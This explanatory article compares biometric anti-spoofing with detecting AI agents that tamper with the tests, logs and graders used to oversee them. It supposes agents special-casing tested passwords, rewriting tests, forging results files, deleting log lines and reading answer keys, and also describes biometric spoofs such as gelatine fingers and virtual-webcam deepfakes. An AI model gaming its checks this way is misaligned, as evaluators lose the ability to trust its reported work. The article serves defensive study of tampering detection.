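# Lessons from biometric anti-spoofing for detecting tampering with AI oversight sensors

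## How a sensor can be made to report something false

Biometric anti-spoofing is the branch of security engineering that distinguishes a live person from a copy, such as a printed photograph, silicone mask, replayed video or deepfake. Attacks and countermeasures in the field go back more than two decades. People who evaluate AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own, using software tools) have faced a related problem more recently. They judge an agent by its test results, logs and sometimes camera images, and a capable agent may be able to fake any of these.

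An oversight sensor is any means by which evaluators observe what an AI agent did. The term here includes not only cameras but also logs, test results and automatic graders. Each produces an output from which evaluators have to infer what happened.

Few writers on biometric anti-spoofing or AI oversight compare the two fields. The biometric terms come from published standards, and their AI counterparts are inferences from those standards except where a named work is the source.

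### Two cases

An applicant opens a bank's phone app, photographs her identity card and holds the phone up to her face. No employee is watching, so the software has to decide whether the person on the card is in front of the camera now. Under the European Banking Authority's *Guidelines on the use of Remote Customer Onboarding Solutions* (2022), banks in the European Union should make sure that the photo or video dates from the moment of the check, run a liveness check, and use a reliable algorithm to compare the face with the picture on the document. The liveness check may be active, which means that the customer has to do something, or passive, which means that the software only analyses the data it received. Banks should also use secure communication channels and provide a secure environment for the code that runs on the customer's device.

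The second case comes from Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*. An AI agent has to repair a login page that lets people in when they leave the password field empty. Two tests check that the repaired page rejects an empty password and a missing one. Another check looks in the security log for a record of a blocked login. The grading also includes a list of steps the agent should have taken, such as reading the login code and running the tests, and a language model grades the quality of the code. Anthropic uses this many graders for illustration. Evaluations usually rely on unit tests (small programs that check one behaviour each) and a language model with a marking scheme.

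Anthropic distinguishes the transcript, which is the full record of what the agent wrote and did, from the outcome, which is the final state of the environment. A flight-booking agent may say at the end of its transcript that it booked a flight, but success depends on whether a reservation exists in the database. The evaluator cannot see the outcome directly either. She queries the database and reads the reply, which is much better evidence than the agent's claim but still reaches her through a sensor.

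### The chain from scene to decision

Both cases run through the same four stages.

| Stage | The bank's app | The evaluation of the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Scene | The face in front of the phone | The repaired code and the running login page |
| Sensor | The camera | The tests and the program that writes the security log |
| Channel | The path from the camera through the phone's software and the network to the bank | The files and messages that carry results to the grader |
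| Decision | The software that scores the image and accepts or rejects it | The grader, and whoever acts on its score |

This table is coarser than the diagram in the international standard, which marks nine points of attack on a biometric system. It also has no single place for an automatic grader, which belongs to the decision stage when its score is the verdict but is another sensor when a person reads the score and then decides.

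An attacker at the scene leaves the equipment alone and changes what is in front of it. For example, the attacker holds up a photograph of the customer, and the camera accurately records the photograph. The agent could do something similar by writing code that rejects only the two passwords in the tests and still admits anyone who types a single space. The tests would run correctly and pass. The agent could just as easily put a genuine "blocked" event in the log by deliberately failing one login.

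At the sensor stage, the attacker alters or replaces the measuring device. An agent could rewrite the two tests so that they pass no matter what the login page does, or switch off the program that writes the log.

At the channel stage, the sensor works and the attacker swaps its data afterwards. CEN's *Biometric data injection attack detection* (2024), a specification from the European standards committee, covers attacks that replace the captured sample before the system extracts its features (the numerical description of the face that it will compare). ISO/IEC's *Biometric data injection attack detection* (2025), a first working draft from the international standards bodies, gives the example of a deepfake that reaches a bank through a virtual webcam, a program that poses as a camera. The draft treats the deepfake (the instrument) and the virtual webcam (the method) separately because a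 system can defend against either. An agent would do the equivalent by overwriting the results file after the tests have run and before the grader opens it.

The last stage is the decision. An attacker who can change the acceptance threshold or the stored reference picture does not need a mask. Even read access helps. Busch (2024), in *Presentation Attack Detection*, names the database of stored references as one of three main points of attack, along with the capture device and the transmission of data, because attackers can obtain references from it. For an agent, the counterparts are the scoring code, which it might edit, and the answer key, which it might read.

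In both cases, the party under examination also controls much of the chain, which makes all four stages harder to defend. The bank's applicant supplies her own phone and camera. An agent often works on the same computer that holds the tests and the logs. NIST, the US standards institute, points out that the ability to write and run code creates many unintended ways to get a good score, and evaluators have already caught models using some of them.

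### Presentation attacks, injection attacks and honest use

The standard vocabulary comes from ISO/IEC's *Biometric presentation attack detection* (2023), Part 1 of the 30107 series. A presentation attack means presenting something to the capture device to interfere with how the system works. Presentation attack detection (PAD) means automatically distinguishing such attacks from honest use. The series considers only sensors that are operating properly, and it excludes attacks on the channel and attacks that modify, replace or remove the sensor.

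An injection attack puts fake data into the system after the sensor, or in place of it. NIST's *Glossary* uses the term slightly more broadly, for any untrusted biometric data or media that an attacker feeds into a program, including a forged picture of an identity card. The narrower sense is more useful for comparing biometrics with AI oversight because it separates attacks on the channel from attacks on the scene.

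A bona fide presentation is an honest use of the sensor by a real person. Part 1 defines it by the absence of any goal of interfering. Part 3 of the series, ISO/IEC's *Biometric presentation attack detection* (2023) on testing and reporting, defines it by how the system's policy intends people to use the device, and includes clumsy and untrained users who act in good faith. The difference matters because, as ISO/IEC acknowledge in a note, PAD cannot infer what a person intended, and a system may be unable to tell an attack from a presentation that merely breaks the rules of use. For example, someone wearing a scarf and sunglasses may be hiding their face or may just be dressed for cold weather.

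Evaluators of AI have resolved the same difficulty in the opposite way. For NIST, an unintended solution invalidates a measurement if it violates the evaluator's intent, regardless of what the model understood or should have understood. The evaluator of the login repair can therefore reject a pass that doesn't reflect a real repair without first determining what the agent was trying to do, which is hard to establish.

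An impostor tries to make the system recognise him as somebody else, which is impersonation, while a concealer tries to keep it from recognising him as anyone it knows, which is evasion. Busch connects impersonation with access control and evasion with watchlists, and shows a man's fingerprint with a Z-shaped alteration. An agent that makes a failed repair look successful is impersonating, and one that deletes the log lines recording a forbidden action is evading. ISO/IEC notes that a single attacker might do both at once, and so might an agent that rewrites a test and then removes the trace of the edit.

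An attack species is a class of fakes made by the same method but copying different people's features. Testers also call the method a "recipe". Busch describes one from 1999 in which the attacker lifts a fingerprint from a glass or CD cover with iron powder and tape, scans it, corrects and inverts the image, prints it on a transparent slide, and uses the slide to produce a circuit board photochemically. All fake fingers made from that recipe belong to one species, regardless of who left the print. In AI evaluation, a species might be all the cases in which an agent edits the test file, across many unrelated tasks.

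### Whose face, a live face, and a face from the camera

People often confuse three checks on the bank's image. Matching checks whose face it shows, presentation attack detection (PAD) checks whether a live face was in front of the sensor, and injection detection checks whether the image came from the camera.

A thief who shows his own face alongside a stolen card is a live person in front of the real camera, so only matching catches him. If he holds up a photograph of the card's owner, the face matches and the image did come from the camera, so presentation attack detection (PAD) has to catch him. If he instead feeds in an old selfie video of the owner through a virtual webcam, the face matches, and PAD may well accept the video because it shows a living person with no paper edge or screen border around her. The only thing wrong is that the video didn't come from the camera.

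Presentation attack detection (PAD) is commonly called "liveness detection", though ISO/IEC treat liveness detection as a subset of PAD. In Busch's example, a person who makes up his face to resemble someone else is alive, so a liveness check alone is not enough. Many honest customers also wear makeup, so its presence does not by itself indicate an attack.

For the login repair, the three questions are whether the results match what the task called for, whether a working login page produced them, and whether the record came unaltered from the tests. If an agent fails at the repair and leaves the failing results alone, only the first answer is no. If its code special-cases the two tested passwords, only the second is no. If it forges the results file, the first answer is yes and the third is no, and the second may be impossible to check because the tests may never have run. A grader that compares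 results with expected values checks only the first question.

The AI term "measurement tampering" covers most ways a sensor can be made to report something false. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) uses it for cases where an AI system manipulates several measurements so that a result looks good although the intended outcome did not occur. An everyday example from the paper is a coding model that forces its unit tests to pass instead of completing the task. When every measurement looks good, the paper calls the case a real positive if the outcome occurred and a fake positive if it did not.

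### Two error rates and a threshold

ISO/IEC define separate rates for a detector's two kinds of error. The attack presentation classification error rate (APCER) measures missed attacks, and the bona fide presentation classification error rate (BPCER) measures honest users turned away.

APCER for a species = attacks of that species that the detector accepts as genuine ÷ all attacks of that species

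BPCER = honest presentations that the detector rejects as attacks ÷ all honest presentations

APCER is calculated for one species at a time, and ISO/IEC explain why with an example. Testers try ten species on two systems, a hundred times each. The first system detects every attack from nine species and none from the tenth, for an overall detection rate of 90%. The second detects 85% of attacks from each species. An attacker who learns about the tenth species can get past the first system every time, so its worst APCER is 100%, compared with 15% for the second. If something prevents attackers from using the tenth species, the first system is better.

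Most detectors produce a score and compare it with a threshold. In the invented example below, a higher score means the face looks more genuine, and the detector accepts anything at or above the threshold. Five of the ten presentations are real customers and five are printed photos.

| Score | Presentation | Threshold 50 | Threshold 60 | Threshold 75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95 | Customer | accept | accept | accept |
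| 88 | Customer | accept | accept | accept |
| 76 | Customer | accept | accept | accept |
| 71 | Photo | accept (error) | accept (error) | reject |
| 64 | Customer | accept | accept | reject (error) |
| 58 | Photo | accept (error) | reject | reject |
| 52 | Customer | accept | reject (error) | reject (error) |
| 41 | Photo | reject | reject | reject |
| 30 | Photo | reject | reject | reject |
| 12 | Photo | reject | reject | reject |
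| | **APCER** | 2 of 5 = 40% | 1 of 5 = 20% | 0 of 5 = 0% |
| | **BPCER** | 0 of 5 = 0% | 1 of 5 = 20% | 2 of 5 = 40% |

Raising the threshold from 50 to 75 rejects the photos but also two of the five customers. No threshold brings both error rates to zero, because the two groups' scores overlap, and only a better detector would separate them.

Busch tells testers to fix APCER at a stated level, such as 5%, and report the BPCER that goes with it, rather than summarize the detector by the middle column, where the two rates are equal. One reason to follow this advice is that attacks and honest uses rarely come in equal numbers. Suppose 10,000 people apply for a bank account and ten of them are attackers with printed photos. At a threshold of 60, the bank stops eight attackers and turns away 1,998 honest customers. An evaluator who screens thousands of agent runs for rare tampering would likewise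 spend nearly all her time on false alarms.

To compare detectors without choosing a threshold, researchers often use AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen genuine case a higher score than a randomly chosen fake. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The five customers and five photos in the table form 25 such pairs. The three highest-scoring customers each scored higher than all five photos, the customer at 64 scored higher than four, and the customer at 52 scored higher than three. That makes 22 pairs out of 25, an AUROC of 0.88.

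Roger and colleagues apply the same measure to tampering, with a real positive and a fake positive in each pair. They leave out every case in which some measurement already looks bad, because when a test visibly fails, the evaluator knows something is wrong without a tampering detector.

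## Traces that photos, screens and masks leave in an image

A passive detector works only from the captured picture or video, much as an evaluator might check a finished log for signs of editing. Passive detection can work on faces because a fake usually involves more steps than capturing a real face. Somebody photographs the victim and prints the photograph or shows it on a screen, and the bank's camera then photographs the print or screen. Each step loses some detail and adds traces such as ink dots, glare or a grid of pixels. A mask involves fewer steps but puts another material where the skin should be.

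Ming, Visani and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey On Anti-Spoofing Methods For Face Recognition with RGB Cameras*, reviewed more than 50 methods that look for traces of photos, screens and masks with an ordinary colour camera. They knew of no generally accepted method that could handle every type of attack. Each trace depends on a physical difference between a face and a fake, so looking for it stops working once attackers have a fake without that difference.

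### Gelatine fingers

Some early fingerprint devices captured hardly any clues that could distinguish a fake finger from a real one. *Impact of Artificial "Gummy" Fingers on Fingerprint Systems* (Matsumoto, Matsumoto and colleagues, 2002) tested artificial gelatine fingers on 11 devices. Some devices had optical sensors, which photograph the finger's ridges, and others had capacitive sensors, which measure the ridges electrically. The fakes included copies of live fingers and of prints left on glass. All 11 devices accepted them at "extremely high rates".

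The devices compared ridge patterns, and a good copy has the right pattern whatever it is made of. Patents of the time already described "live and well" checks, but Matsumoto and colleagues noted that manufacturers usually didn't mention whether their products included them. Gelatine is cheap and easy to buy, so people could carry out the attack without a laboratory.

Faces are easier still to copy, because people publish photographs of themselves.

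### Printed photographs

Paper and ink reflect light differently from skin, and a printed face has gone through a camera twice, losing fine detail along the way. Ming and colleagues describe a 2004 method by Li and colleagues that measured this loss with a Fourier transform, which splits an image into patterns of light and dark from coarse to fine. The method rejected a face if the share of the image's energy in the fine patterns fell below a threshold. It caught small, poor prints, but a photograph of about 12 by 8 centimetres, or one printed at 600 dots per inch, was enough to defeat it.

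Later methods analysed the texture itself. The most widely used tool was the local binary pattern, which describes each pixel by comparing it with its eight neighbours. Suppose a 3 by 3 patch has the brightness values 52, 60, 71 in the top row, 48, 55, 66 in the middle row and 50, 54, 58 in the bottom row. Clockwise from the top left, each neighbour gets a 1 if it is at least as bright as the centre pixel (55) and a 0 if it is darker.

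| | Top left | Top | Top right | Right | Bottom right | Bottom | Bottom left | Left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 52 | 60 | 71 | 66 | 58 | 54 | 50 | 48 |
| At least 55? | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Place value | 128 | 64 | 32 | 16 | 8 | 4 | 2 | 1 |

The code is 01111000 in binary, or 64 + 32 + 16 + 8 = 120. It describes an edge, with the bright side at the upper right. If the lamp behind the camera gets brighter and every value rises by 40, the code is still 120. Kot (2017) points out in a lecture on recaptured images that the pattern stays the same as long as the brightness values keep their order, and that calculating it takes little computation.

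A patch of speckle might have the same centre but neighbours that alternate between lighter and darker, with rows of 62, 51, 60, then 50, 55, 49, then 63, 52, 61. Its code is 10101010, or 170. This code switches between 0 and 1 eight times around the circle, compared with twice for the first code. Smooth edges and spots produce few switches, while noise and fine print patterns can produce many.

A single pixel's code can't show whether an image is fake, so the detector counts how often each code occurs. Määttä and colleagues used this method to detect fake faces in 2011. They shrank each face to 64 by 64 pixels, then counted each code with at most two switches separately and all other codes together, which gives 59 counts with eight neighbours. They counted the codes over the whole face, again over the whole face with 16 neighbours (243 counts), and in each of nine overlapping regions. This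 produced 59 + 243 + 9 × 59 = 833 numbers per face. A support vector machine, a standard program that learns a boundary between two groups of examples, then separated real faces from fakes.

Boulkenafet and colleagues improved on this in 2015 by computing the patterns on colour channels, since printers and screens reproduce a limited range of colours. De Freitas Pereira, Komulainen and colleagues extended the pattern over time in *Face liveness detection using dynamic texture*. Their version compares a pixel with its neighbours in the same frame and in the frames before and after, so it picks up how the fine texture of a face moves.

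According to Ming and colleagues, texture is the most widely used clue, and it reveals photographs, video replays and crude masks. It fails when the fake's surface resembles skin closely enough, as a good silicone mask's can.

Other methods use gloss, because skin and flat paper produce different highlights. In 2010, Bai and colleagues separated the mirror-like part of the reflected light from the rest of the image, measured how sharply it changes from pixel to pixel, and fitted a curve to the distribution of those changes. The shape of the curve differs between a face and a print, and a small patch of the image is enough to show the difference. The method also covers video replays, but it needs high contrast and any blur undermines it, so a fake without the gloss of skin can pass if the picture is slightly out of focus.

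Motion seemed a stronger clue against photographs because a face, unlike a sheet of paper, has depth. When somebody turns their head slightly, the nose moves further across the image than the ears, whereas all parts of a photograph slid sideways move by the same amount. In 2005, Kollreider and colleagues used this difference by calculating optical flow, the shift of each small region between frames, and scoring how well it matched the movement of a real head. The method detected even photographs bent round a cylinder. Glasses could cause errors because they cover the outer parts of the face but sit close to the camera.

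Blinking is simpler to check. People blink 15 to 30 times a minute, and a camera that takes 15 frames a second will usually catch at least two frames of each blink. In 2007 Pan and colleagues modelled the sequence from open to closed to open again, which an intact photograph cannot produce. An attacker can get past this check by cutting the eyes out of the photograph and blinking behind it. A video of the victim includes blinks, small head movements and changes of expression, so natural motion does not distinguish a tablet replay from a live face.

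### Replays on a screen

A replay leaves traces of the screen in the image. Displays and camera sensors are both grids of pixels. When two fine grids overlap and their spacings differ slightly, they go in and out of alignment, producing broad bands called a moiré pattern. For example, if a strip of the image covers 50 rows of screen pixels and 48 rows of sensor pixels, the grids go out of alignment and back twice, so two bands cross the strip.

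Between 2012 and 2015, Pinto and colleagues developed a way to find these bands, and Ming and colleagues describe the method in detail. The software blurs each frame and subtracts the blurred copy from the original, which removes most of the face and leaves fine noise, including any moiré. A Fourier transform of this residue concentrates a regular pattern into strong peaks, while random noise spreads out. The software then takes one line from each frame's transform, lays the lines side by side to show how the peaks change over time, and passes the picture to a texture classifier.

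Moiré appears only when the camera can partly resolve the screen's grid, which suggests that finer displays weaken the clue. In *Learning Deep Models for Face Anti-Spoofing*, Liu, Jourabloo and Liu (2018) already considered the devices in earlier test collections out of date. One collection from 2012 had shown its fake faces on an iPhone 3GS and an early iPad. Their own collection, with 4,620 videos of 165 people, used an iPad Pro, an iPhone 7, a Galaxy S8 and a computer monitor.

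Some methods also look beyond the face for a tablet's black border, the white margin of a print or the fingers holding it. In 2016 Patel and colleagues combined a border check with a check on the distance between the eyes, which shows whether the face is implausibly near or far. Together the two checks removed almost 95% of the lowest-quality attacks. However, the border check can also reject an honest user in a black T-shirt against a dark background, and it doesn't work if the border is out of view.

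Flatness is harder for the attacker to hide, because a screen is flat whatever it shows. An ordinary camera doesn't measure depth, but software can estimate it from several views (dedicated depth and infrared cameras capture it more directly). In 2013, Wang and colleagues did this by tracking points such as the corners of the eyes while the head turned, then using their positions to reconstruct a rough three-dimensional shape. From the side, a real face keeps its shape, while a photograph looks like a line. The method needs several good views and accurate tracking, and it fails against any fake that has the shape of a face.

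### Masks and the pulse

Even a rigid mask has the three-dimensional shape of a face and moves with the wearer's head. Texture still helped to detect masks at first. In 2013 Erdogmus and colleagues released the first public collection of mask attacks and found that local binary patterns, which describe texture, could detect them. Silicone masks then made texture much less useful because they imitate skin. In 2020 Ming and colleagues considered good masks rare because they were expensive and usually required a 3D scan with the victim's cooperation, but expected them to become more common as 3D scanners spread.

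A mask has no blood flowing through it, though. Blood absorbs more light than the tissue around it, so skin changes colour very slightly with every heartbeat. People can't normally see the change, but a camera can record it, and measuring it is called remote photoplethysmography (rPPG). Seibold and colleagues (2025), in *High-quality deepfakes have a heart!*, extract a pulse from a face video as follows.

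1. Software finds landmarks on the face in each frame and connects them into a mesh of 918 triangles. It moves every triangle to a fixed position, so that a turn of the head doesn't look like a change of colour.
2. It averages the colour of the face in each frame over a window of ten seconds. It then combines red, green and blue into a single signal, using a formula designed to work across skin tones and under coloured light.
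3. A filter removes everything slower than 42 or faster than 180 beats a minute.
4. A Fourier transform shows how strong the signal is at each remaining frequency.
5. The software repeats these calculations for two patches of background and subtracts the result. Flickering lamps and video compression affect the wall as well as the face, while a pulse affects only the face.
6. The strongest remaining peak gives the heart rate. A peak at 1.2 cycles per second, for instance, means 72 beats a minute.

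Measuring the pulse takes time. Errors against a reference measurement had a standard deviation of 1.39 beats a minute with ten-second windows and 4.15 with five-second windows. A two-second glance at a phone gives the software little data.

In 2016, two groups first used the pulse to detect fake faces. Li and colleagues measured it over the lower half of the face. Liu, Yuen and colleagues measured it in several regions and checked that the regions shared the same rhythm, giving more weight to those with a clear signal. Both methods detected photographs and masks, including realistic masks. A mask blocks the light that would otherwise reach the skin and return to the camera.

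Pulse checks didn't reliably catch video replays, because a good recording captures the colour changes in a living person's skin and a good screen can reproduce them. Li and colleagues therefore added a texture check after the pulse check, so that the pulse check would stop photographs and masks and the texture check would stop replays. A silicone mask can get past the texture check and a replay can get past the pulse check, but neither gets past both. A new attack therefore doesn't necessarily make an older check obsolete, since the check remains useful as long as some attackers use fakes that leave the trace it detects.

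### Deepfakes with someone else's heartbeat

Pulse signals also looked promising for detecting deepfakes. Face-swapping software is designed to produce a convincing appearance and doesn't explicitly model blood flow, so researchers assumed that swapping a face would remove the signs of a heartbeat from the video. In 2020, Ming and colleagues described the results of a detector based partly on pulse signals as very encouraging.

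Seibold and colleagues tested the assumption. They filmed each of 12 people 10 to 20 times in a studio, against a white background and under even white light. They also recorded some participants' heartbeats with medical sensors. They then trained a separate face-swapping network for each pair of people and made 858 deepfakes to compare with 156 unaltered videos. They made another 32 deepfakes with DeepFaceLive, a free program for swapping faces in real time. In each deepfake, one person's face replaces the face of the person in a "driver" video, who supplies the movements and expressions.

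Every deepfake in the group's own collection had a detectable heart rate, which came from the driver. In genuine videos, the extracted pulse differed from the measured heart rate by an average of 1.80 beats a minute. In the deepfakes, it differed from the driver's measured heart rate by an average of 1.85 beats with the group's own networks and 3.24 with DeepFaceLive. The heart rate in the fakes also rose and fell with the driver's, with a median correlation of 0.55 for the group's own networks and 0.89 for DeepFaceLive (1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation). The finished video therefore shows the victim's face with the impostor's pulse, and it would pass a bank's check that only looks for a plausible heartbeat.

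The studio conditions probably favoured this result. The group had good light, little movement and high-quality video, whereas a phone call over a weak connection would damage the signal in both genuine and fake videos. Relative to the noise, the pulse was weaker in the deepfakes than in the originals. In FaceForensics++, an older public collection with poorer video, the correlations with the driver ranged from -0.23 to 0.91, and some of the extracted heart rates were implausible. That may help explain why earlier researchers saw no heartbeat.

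It is also doubtful that the earlier detectors were measuring heartbeats. Seibold and colleagues cite 2020 work by Ciftci and colleagues in which signals above the human heart-rate range separated real videos from fakes better than signals within it. The detectors apparently picked up some other trace of the forgery. Such a detector can work well on a test collection, but its users would be wrong about why it works and would have little idea when it would fail.

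Seibold and colleagues suggest replacing the single pulse for the whole face with a map of blood flow across it. Blood reaches different parts of the face in a pattern that depends on anatomy, and a face swap may carry over the pulse without reproducing that pattern. They trained a neural network on such maps from part of their collection and reached an AUROC of 0.874, meaning that it misranked about one in eight pairs of a real and a fake example. They call this result preliminary and expect that attackers may try to imitate blood-flow patterns. The security researcher Bruce Schneier was more definite, predicting in *Another Move in the Deepfake Creation/Detection Arms Race* (2025) that AI models will start mimicking the local pattern too.

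### Networks that learn their own clues

Researchers had chosen all the earlier clues by hand. In 2014 Yang and colleagues gave face images to a neural network designed to recognise objects, then passed the features it computed to a support vector machine. This beat almost every existing method on photographs and replays. By 2016 Patel and colleagues had a network that classified images as real or fake without a separate classifier. They trained it first on large collections of ordinary images and faces and then adjusted it on fake faces, because the collections of fakes were too small to train it from scratch.

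A network trained only on the labels "live" and "fake" can use any difference between the two groups. Liu and colleagues warned that it might learn to recognise the border of a tablet, for example, and fail when the border is out of the picture. They gave their network the more specific task of predicting the face's depth and pulse.

For each live face, they fitted a three-dimensional face model to the image and turned it into a 32 by 32 map of depth, with 1 for the nearest point (usually the nose) and 0 for the furthest. For every print and replay, the correct answer was a map of zeros, since paper and screens are flat. A further part of the network received a sequence of frames and had to predict the strength of the pulse at each of 50 frequencies. Its target for a live face came from a patch of forehead in a steady video of the same person. For a fake, the target was again all zeros. The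 final score adds up the two predictions:

score = ‖pulse‖² + 0.015 × ‖depth map‖²

The double bars stand for the overall size of a prediction. A face with a strong predicted pulse and a pronounced shape scores high and passes as live.

The network estimates depth from a flat image, whether the face is real or fake, rather than measuring it as a depth camera does. Liu and colleagues call the output "pseudo-depth". Training on depth maps pushes the network to use fine texture across the whole face that differs between flat and solid surfaces, rather than a single giveaway at the edge. The pulse target is similarly artificial, since a replay may contain a real pulse and the network must still learn to output zero.

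To see whether the extra targets helped, they trained several versions of the network on data from 20 people in their own collection and tested them on Oulu-NPU, a collection from another laboratory. With false detections held to 1%, the plain live-or-fake network had a true detection rate of 8.5%. A network trained on depth reached 40.2%, and the full version with depth and pulse reached 45.8%. The advantage was much smaller when they allowed 10% false detections, with the plain network reaching 71.4% and the full one 81%.

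Early results on unfamiliar recordings were generally poor. Researchers often summarise them by the half total error rate, which is the average of APCER (the share of attacks accepted) and BPCER (the share of honest users rejected). Random guessing gives 50%. When trained on one of two collections from 2012 and tested on the other, earlier methods based on local binary patterns had error rates between 40% and 61%. The network from Liu and colleagues had error rates of 27.6% in one direction and 28.4% in the other, which were the best results at the time but still far too high for a bank.

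### Performance in 2026

Detectors now usually start from a much larger network already trained on huge numbers of ordinary images. *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Domain-Generalizable Face Anti-Spoofing* (Feng, Gallin-Martel and colleagues, 2026) compared 15 such networks. Those trained on images without human labels generally did better than those trained to name objects. The best, a version of Meta's DINOv2, reached an average AUROC of 0.9625 on collections it hadn't trained on.

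In the standard test, researchers train a detector on three of four collections, test it on the fourth, and average the results over all four combinations. In 2021 a method called DRDG had an average half total error rate of 15.67% on this test, and by 2024 GAC-FAS had reached 6.52%. Yusuf, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Predictive Low-Rank Adaptation for Face Presentation Attack Detection*, report 3.74%. During training, their network learns to tell live faces from fakes and to predict the features of hidden patches of a face from the visible ones. With a fifth collection added to the training data, the error fell to 2.35%.

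Feng and colleagues list an even lower error, 1.33%, for I-FAS, which combines an image network with a language model. I-FAS has about 3.1 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), while their own image-only detector has 87 million and an error of 7.63%. The listed results may not be directly comparable, because they include FLIP's 3.01%, which Yusuf and colleagues count among the results that used the fifth collection.

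Detectors already make few errors when the test recordings come from the same collection as the training data. Khan (2026), in *Face Presentation Attack Detection via Content-Adaptive Spatial Operators*, describes a network that detects attacks from a single image and is small enough to run on a phone. The network made no errors on two collections of photographs and replays, and had a half total error rate of 0.44% on Oulu-NPU. On SiW-Mv2, which has 14 types of attack, the rate was 3.11%.

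These numbers probably overstate the detectors' accuracy somewhat. The four collections in the standard test date from 2012 to 2017, so their attacks use old screens and printers. Yusuf and colleagues used labelled examples from the fourth collection to choose which saved version of their network to test, and Feng and colleagues set their detector's threshold on the test data itself. A bank can't do either for an attacker it hasn't encountered. When Yusuf and colleagues trained on three of the old collections and tested on CelebA-Spoof, their network accepted 11.29% of attacks and rejected 10.20% of honest users.

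Error rates also differ widely between attacks, which the averages don't show. Yusuf and colleagues left each of the 14 attack types in SiW-Mv2 out of training in turn, then tested the network on the missing type. The half total error rate was 0.19% for silicone masks, once the most advanced fakes in the sequence. It was 9.22% for video replays, a much older and cheaper attack, and 12.49% for attempts to obscure the face.

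## Why detectors fail on new attacks and new cameras

Some of the differences that a network learns from labelled faces come from how researchers recorded the examples, not from the fakes themselves. Suppose a laboratory films volunteers beside a window, where their pictures have an average brightness between 120 and 160, and films printed photographs in a back room, where the average is between 80 and 110. A detector that accepts everything above 115 makes no errors on these recordings. But in a bank's app, it rejects customers who apply in the evening, when their pictures have a brightness of about 90, and accepts a thief who holds a print up to the light.

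Researchers call this shortcut learning. Most real shortcuts are harder to spot than brightness, but their effect appears when the recordings change. In *Foundation and Multimodal Large Language Models for Face Presentation and Morph Attack*, Otroshi Shahreza, Khan and colleagues (2026) trained detectors on one public collection at a time and tested them on four. DeepPixBiS, a compact network, averaged 3.4% error on the collection it had trained on and 43.1% on the others, where guessing would give 50%.

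The edge of a tablet is a less clear case than brightness. Liu and colleagues warned against relying on it, but *Learning Multiple Explainable and Generalizable Cues for Face Anti-spoofing* (2022) deliberately uses the edge of the screen or paper, along with moiré patterns, to make a detector work on unfamiliar recordings. Both choices are reasonable, because an attacker can keep the edge out of the picture, but every tablet has one, so the clue still works with a different camera.

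### Training on three collections and testing on the fourth

To expose shortcuts, researchers test a detector on another laboratory's recordings. They mostly use four public collections of face videos.

| Collection | Contents |
|---|---|
| CASIA-FASD | Warped photos, cut photos and replays, in varied lighting |
| Replay-Attack | High-resolution prints and replays, with a fixed display |
| MSU-MFSD | Prints, and replays on a phone and a tablet |
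| OULU-NPU | Several kinds of print and replay, filmed with six different phones |

The usual test goes as follows, with some details from Yusuf and colleagues.

1. Train the detector on three collections, such as OULU-NPU, CASIA-FASD and Replay-Attack. The software takes a frame from each video, crops it to the face with a margin, and resizes it to 224 by 224 pixels.
2. Choose a threshold on a separate set of development videos and leave it fixed.
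3. Run the detector on the test videos of the fourth collection, here MSU-MFSD, and count the attacks it accepts and the honest users it rejects.
4. Calculate the half total error rate, (APCER + BPCER) ÷ 2.
5. Repeat the procedure with each of the other collections as the test, and average the four results.

The detector from Yusuf and colleagues had error rates of 2.50% on MSU-MFSD, 3.33% on CASIA-FASD, 5.25% on Replay-Attack and 3.89% on OULU-NPU, an average of 3.74%.

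Results on this test have improved greatly. *DINOFAS* (Ibrahim, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) lists an average error of 23.07% for MADDG, a method Shao and colleagues developed in 2019. *CPG-PAD* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports an error of 2.08% with the three training collections and 1.19% with a fifth collection added.

Like many other groups, Zhang and colleagues set the threshold using the test scores. Setting it on validation data instead raised their average error only slightly, from 2.08% to 2.28%. But stricter security would turn away more honest users than that average suggests. When they allowed only 1% of attacks through, the detector rejected 5.01% of honest users on average and 8% on CASIA-FASD. At the average rate, a bank with 10,000 honest applicants would turn away about 500 of them.

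The low averages depend on training with several collections. When Yusuf and colleagues trained on a single collection, the average error was 11.36%, ranging from 4.63% (trained on Replay-Attack, tested on CASIA-FASD) to 20.10% (trained on CASIA-FASD, tested on OULU-NPU). The best detectors of Otroshi Shahreza and colleagues had errors of 0.4% on their own collection and 19.8% on others. Yusuf and colleagues used labelled target examples to help choose their network, which may explain part of the difference between the two groups' results.

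Two collections usually differ in cameras, people, lighting and fakes at once, so a test across them can't show which difference caused an error. Ramachandra, Vetrekar and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupled Representation Learning for Face Presentation Attack Detection under Smart Glass Capture*, kept the camera and the type of fake the same and changed the scene. They used Ray-Ban Meta glasses to film 50 volunteers and 15 people wearing silicone masks. Some recordings show a person sitting in a car one to two metres away, and others show a person walking towards the glasses from about six metres, indoors or outdoors. They set the threshold to accept 1% of attacks in the validation data, and their own detector had the following results.

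| Trained on | Tested on | Attacks accepted | Honest users rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | Car | 0.23% | 0% |
| Walking | Walking | 5.16% | 24.71% |
| Walking | Car | 0.04% | 38.37% |
| Car | Walking | 20.52% | 1.99% |

The exact percentages are very uncertain because there were only four masks, and each of the three runs tested on just one of them. The 95% confidence interval for the 38.37% runs from 0% to 99.91%. However, all seven detectors in the comparison failed in the same direction. After training on walkers, they accepted almost no attacks in the car but rejected between 38% and 100% of honest users. After training in the car, they accepted between 21% and 100% of attacks by people walking. The change of scene apparently shifted the scores of live faces and masks in the same direction, so the old threshold was in the wrong place.

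The half total error rate doesn't show such a shift because it averages the share of honest users rejected and the share of attacks accepted. After training on walkers, a detector called SAFAS had an average error of 33.8% in the car, where it rejected two-thirds of honest users. After training in the car, it had an average error of 41.4% on walkers and accepted 83% of attacks. A bank would notice the first failure within hours from customers' complaints, but it might not notice the second until money went missing.

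### Fakes of an unfamiliar kind

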